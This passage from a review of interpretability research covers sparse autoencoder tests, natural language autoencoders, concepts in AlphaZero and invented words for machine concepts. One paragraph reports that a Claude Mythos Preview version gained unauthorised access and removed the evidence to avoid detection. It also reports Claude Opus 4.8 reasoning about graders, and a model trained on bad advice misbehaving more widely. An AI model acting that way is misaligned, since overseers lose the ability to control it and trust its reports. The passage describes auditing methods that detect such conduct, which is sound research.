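When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, Top-k, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, Top-k recovered almost every one, but the other three still failed. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

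They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. In some, they fixed the directions at random values or let them move only slightly from a random start. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned the network's features, these versions should do much worse.

The versions whose directions could move slightly did almost as well as ordinary ones. The names of their features predicted activations with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the ordinary versions. They did just as well in a test of editing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Features from the restricted autoencoders also had plausible names, including "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

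"Slightly" is a little misleading, because these directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting point. A direction can do that and still have a component of 0.6, perpendicular to the starting point, that training chose (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The versions with completely fixed directions are a fairer test of randomness, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85) and editing (about 0.6 against 0.73).

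Fixed random directions matched ordinary sparse autoencoders in one test, which used the single best feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. Both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

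### Checking features against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, designed a harder test for image models. They first found the features that best matched each of 312 labelled attributes in photographs of birds. Then they used an image generator to change only one attribute, for example by giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. They made 2,933 of these before-and-after pairs, and another 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object was removed from the second image.

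Their score adds the increase in how often the features for the new attribute are active after the edit to the decrease in how often those for the old attribute are. Suppose there are 100 pairs. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, the increase is 0.35. If the "plain" features switch off in 30 and on in 10, the decrease is 0.20, and the score is 0.55.

Trained autoencoders got positive scores, while untrained ones scored close to zero. Some older measures did not distinguish the two, and one scored the untrained autoencoders higher. This shows that training finds something that responds to real changes in a picture. It doesn't fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, because an untrained autoencoder is easier to beat than one with random directions and a trained encoder.

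The edits also revealed a problem that matching alone had missed. In Top-k autoencoders for birds, adding features improved the match with the labels up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Some of the extra features had probably learned things that merely occur alongside an attribute. All the autoencoders matched the labels less well than linear probes did, as expected, because the probes were trained on those labels. As in Network Dissection, a feature gets no credit for detecting something the labels leave out.

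In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Rare features in GPT-2 stayed active in an average of 64.5 per cent of paraphrases when the autoencoder allowed 32 active features, but in only 49.7 per cent when it allowed 128, even though the reconstructions had improved.

This happens because a Top-k autoencoder keeps only its few highest-scoring features. Suppose the last place goes to a feature with a score of 0.51, and the next one has 0.50. A small change in wording can reverse their order, and the first feature then drops to zero even though its score has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps such features ahead of those ranked just below them, which raised the figure for rare features by about nine percentage points. However, some rare features may represent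 particular words, and those should disappear when the words change.

### What the laboratories did next

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it would give them lower priority. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, a collection of autoencoders that outside researchers can use on its Gemma 3 models.

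In 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for unknown concepts, as Peng and colleagues recommend. They studied models that had learned to give bad advice on one subject and then misbehaved on others. They compared the models' features before and after this training and found one associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in a normal model caused similar misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the altered models made them misbehave less.

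Anthropic's attribution graphs, also from 2025, use transcoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. The approximation is still rough. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the layers of one type in an 18-layer model with transcoders, the altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

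### Sentences instead of labels

A list of active features can be hard to interpret even if every name is right. Features named "test", "hidden" and "answer" might describe a model that is hiding an answer or one that is looking for a hidden test. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

One method, LatentQA, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the second model has just read an instruction to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The first model receives only the activations and has to predict how the reply will sound. A language model that can read the instruction supplies the correct answers for training, so someone still has to decide what to ask.

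Natural language autoencoders need no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first turns an activation vector, h, into a written description. The second reads only the description and tries to recover the activations, ĥ. Training reduces the error:

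‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the first part of a sparse autoencoder's loss, with English text in place of the list of feature strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says the method needs no "extra vocabulary" that someone has to label afterwards. Training was unstable when both models began as exact copies of the model under study, so the researchers first trained them on Claude's summaries of the text that had produced each activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

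Auditors now commonly use these descriptions to examine models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions showed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how a grader would judge its work, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence, the descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

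However, the training objective rewards a description for identifying the activations, whether or not it is true. If the second model can recover the activations from a summary of the prompt, the first can do well by summarising the prompt and adding a plausible guess about what the studied model is computing. Barez and colleagues report that this kind of shortcut is common in models that describe activations, and that some standard tests can be passed without access to the activations. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents predicted how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

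The Opus 4.8 cases are harder to dismiss, because the first model could not have copied "grader" from a prompt that never mentioned one. It could still have guessed, since training tasks often look like tasks that someone will grade. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the part of the activations that supposedly represents the grader and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes extra training for factual accuracy, meant to reduce unsupported claims in the descriptions.

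## Must the concepts be ones people already have?

Almost every method so far ends with a person naming a unit, a direction or a group of pictures. That works best if people already have words for the distinctions that are useful in a capable network, and most researchers have worked as if they do. Barez and colleagues note that concepts that are important in a model but fit no human category remain underexplored.

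People and networks deal with the same world, so we can expect them to share some concepts. The scene classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained developed detectors for lamps and buildings without any object labels. But in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) argued that such findings might not generalise, because the networks had learned from data that people produced, classifiers had to use categories that people chose, and none of the networks was better than people at its task. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), training on human text doesn't guarantee that a model learns human concepts, and concepts differ between cultures and languages.

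DeepMind's AlphaZero was a fairer test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became stronger than any person.

### Familiar concepts in a self-taught player

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an expected result between −1 and 1. A separate search procedure uses the network to explore continuations. McGrath and colleagues (2022, journal version) looked for human chess concepts in the network alone. Their list came partly from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose engineers had written formulas for concepts such as "king safety" and "mobility".

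They trained linear probes to predict each concept's value from the network's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training to see where and when each concept appeared. Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and the probes' accuracy usually stopped improving about halfway through the network's layers.

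They also measured how familiar concepts related to the network's expected result, starting with the difference in the number of each type of piece:

expected result ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawn difference + w₂ × knight difference + … + b)

The tanh function maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. If w₂ is three times w₁, a knight counts for about three pawns in the network's evaluation. By 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values chess players teach beginners. In a similar analysis of broader concepts, material (the total value of the pieces) and space mattered first, while king safety, threats and mobility became important much later.

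Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He described a similar order of learning, in which the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly, the one from 32,000 steps evaluated it well, and later versions improved mainly in king safety.

This is good evidence that some human concepts are useful in chess whether a person or a machine is playing. But probes find only the concepts on the list, and the positions came from human games, where human concepts probably work best. McGrath and colleagues also warn that the probes show only correlation and don't establish that the network uses these concepts.

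As AlphaZero improved late in training, Stockfish's formulas for threats and material became harder to predict from parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues also used a method like CRAFT's to extract patterns without a list of concepts to look for, and they could not explain most of the patterns from the later layers.

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also developed differently from that of human players. It began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike and narrowed its choices until they were about as varied as an even choice among seven. In the earliest recorded games, human players overwhelmingly preferred one first move, and their choices became more varied over the centuries. The probabilities AlphaZero gave to moves depended on its random starting weights. In one well-known opening position, two of four training runs gave a particular reply a probability of about 90 per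 cent, and the other two gave it less than 8 per cent. Experts consider that reply and its main alternative about equally good.

### Looking for what people don't know

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik hoped their decision trees would reveal relationships nobody had recognised. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such knowledge in AlphaZero and teach it to people. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that must help someone solve a task and contain nothing irrelevant, but doesn't need to have a name.

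Their method has four steps:

1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network, one slightly stronger, disagree about the best move.
2. Compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers with several it rejects, and find a direction that separates them.
3. Check whether examples of the candidate concept help another network play better.
4. Check whether the direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

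In the second step, the direction v has to satisfy this condition at each move:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activation vector along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the one along a rejected continuation. Suppose two units have activations (3, 1) and then (2, 4) along the preferred continuation, and (1, 2) and then (1, 5) along the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) works because the preferred continuation has the higher value at both moves, 3 against 1 and then 2 against 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at both moves because 1 is less than 2 and 4 is less than 5. Schut and colleagues looked for directions that used few units, to keep out irrelevant information.

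The student in the third step was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. A concept was kept only if the student learned more from examples of it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

For the fourth step, they collected the main directions of variation in the network's activations, once for human games and once for AlphaZero's. They then tried to rebuild each concept direction from each set:

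novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors are 0.3 and 0.2, the novelty score is 0.1. The researchers kept a concept only if its score stayed positive no matter how many directions they used to rebuild it. This test removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both tests.

This measure compares sets of games and doesn't directly test what people know. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely appears in recorded play, and AlphaZero's network produced the activations for both sets of games. A positive score is therefore a reason to investigate a concept, but it doesn't establish that the concept is new to people.

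### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below, which don't identify the players, come from the journal version (Schut et al., 2025).

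| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The study had four players with a dozen or so puzzles each, so a few easier puzzles in the second set could account for much of one player's improvement. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than particular concepts, although they think this less likely with players of this strength. For comparison, some copies of the student network trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions, so the human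 results can't separate the two explanations.

In one puzzle that illustrates what the players were learning, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position around Black's king, which made a later sacrifice of White's queen worthwhile. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

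Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero combined familiar ideas in a new way. They suggest that its priorities differ from those of human players partly because of how it trained. People play opponents who tire and make mistakes, so they may choose a safe move or a confusing one. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its training did not reward quick wins.

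Schut and colleagues tried to describe this concept in words but warned that their descriptions might miss some of its depth. They admitted that what the concept's puzzles had in common was not immediately clear. If the players did learn the concept, they learned it from examples before anyone could define it.

### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for concepts people don't already have. A chess player can say "fork" instead of explaining each time that one piece attacks two others, and people discussing a network's concepts would need similar shortcuts. A useful word has to cover many cases without being as vague as "thing".

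They also think new words would reduce confirmation bias. The name of OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" suggests that the unit responds to exactly what people mean by "sentiment". They would call it "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the match is partial. Hinton was similarly careful in 1986 about saying what a unit "means".

In a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model. They trained the word's vector on pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contained it. They changed nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't include the word.

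One new word meant "varied". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied. Another new word made it much better at writing responses of a requested length.

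Those two words taught human concepts to a machine, while a third, "good_M", was for teaching a machine's concept to humans. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on responses that Gemma itself had scored high or low. Asking for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe produced an effusive recipe, while asking for an "extremely not good_M" one produced a refusal. On average, Gemma scored responses to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and responses to the second kind 3.2.

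This is weak support for the claim in the paper's title. People learned about "good_M" that Gemma tends to score refusals low and that the sample recipe was effusive, and ordinary English can express both. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept. Their remaining argument, that long descriptions are hard to use and combine, is a good reason to invent a word, but it doesn't show that people can't understand AI without one.

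### A synonym only machines share

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven properties of a response, such as flattery, brevity and deliberate wrongness. Including one of these words in a prompt moved Gemma's responses, on average, 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to the training examples.

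They then asked Gemma what the new words meant. To check its answers, they replaced each new word in the prompt with Gemma's description and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. Long descriptions produced 83 per cent of the intended change on average, while the best single-word synonyms produced 39 per cent. The descriptions worked poorly for some words. For example, one word made Gemma use "like" very often, but a description of it produced only 32 per cent of the intended change.

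Gemma's list of synonyms for a word that meant "in a single sentence" included "lack". Asking for a "lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because few people would take "a lack answer" to mean a short one.

The test therefore measures whether a description works on a model, not whether it informs a person, and "lack" does only the first. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, co-wrote both papers on new words and both chess studies, so the case for machine-only concepts relies heavily on one group of collaborators.

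### What a familiar name makes possible

When a concept has a familiar name, people other than its discoverers can check it. If someone says that a unit detects stripes, anybody can test it on new pictures of zebras and cows. But Gemma's scores for "good_M" can't be wrong, because they define the word. Two researchers could also use a new word for months before noticing that they meant different things by it.

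New words only partly prevent the bias they are meant to avoid. "Sentiment_M" still contains "sentiment", and readers will probably drop the M. A label such as "feature 4,217" avoids this problem but doesn't describe what the feature represents.

Familiar names can also hide misunderstandings, especially when a language model supplies them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of more than 33,000 concepts that a language model named, and warns that such a model might give fluent names to statistical patterns that people would not recognise as concepts. It therefore requires the model's names to fit at least as well as names that people write independently.

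*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) proposes first looking for the distinctions a language model uses, and only then asking whether they translate into human concepts. It separates naming a representation from interpreting it. A new word can refer to a representation no one has interpreted yet, much as astronomers can name an object before they know what it is.

It may also be unclear whether a strange unit detects several things or one thing that has no name. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, so a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars has a single concept. It looks polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. By this definition, though, any unit would have a concept. The AlphaZero study has a stricter requirement, that a concept help a student on new examples, and a concept can meet it without having a name.

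### Whose concepts?

"Human concepts" also differ from one person to another. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A colour-blind person may be unable to see a colour difference that helped produce an image. They conclude that whether a representation is interpretable depends on the observer.

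A causal model can describe how a machine's variables relate to a person's concepts. Properties of the world produce an image, the machine turns the image into its own variables, and a person turns the same image into concepts. In a thought experiment, the person has a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables, and uses them to find out which variable matches which concept. Turning the "striped" knob changes only how striped the animal in the image is.

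A machine variable aligns with a concept if it passes two tests:

- While that concept stays fixed, turning the other knobs does not change the variable.
- Turning the concept's knob steadily up moves the variable, on average, in one direction only.

Suppose the amount of striping, s, and the brightness, b, each range from 0 to 1. The variable 2s + 1 passes both tests. The variable s + b fails the first, because making the picture brighter raises it even if the stripes stay the same. The variable (s − 0.5)² depends only on stripes, but it fails the second test. As s goes from 0 to 1, it falls from 0.25 to 0 and then rises back to 0.25, so it has the same value for a plain animal and a fully striped one.

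Marconato and colleagues show that the first property, called disentanglement, is not enough to make a representation interpretable, although researchers often treat it as a sign of interpretability. A variable can depend on only one concept but in a way too complicated for a person to follow. Alignment also rules out the leakage found in concept bottleneck models.

The definition is most useful when researchers can change one property at a time, as they can with artificial images. This is harder with real photographs, and many human concepts affect one another. Marconato and colleagues extend their account to such cases, but the knobs are then harder to interpret. A variable's alignment with a concept also doesn't show that the network uses that variable.

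Nobody can deliberately vary a concept that nobody has, so these tests cannot identify what a machine-only variable means. But an observer can learn new concepts. If a grandmaster learns one of AlphaZero's ideas well enough to recognise it in new positions, the corresponding direction in the network may become interpretable to that player, even though the network has not changed.
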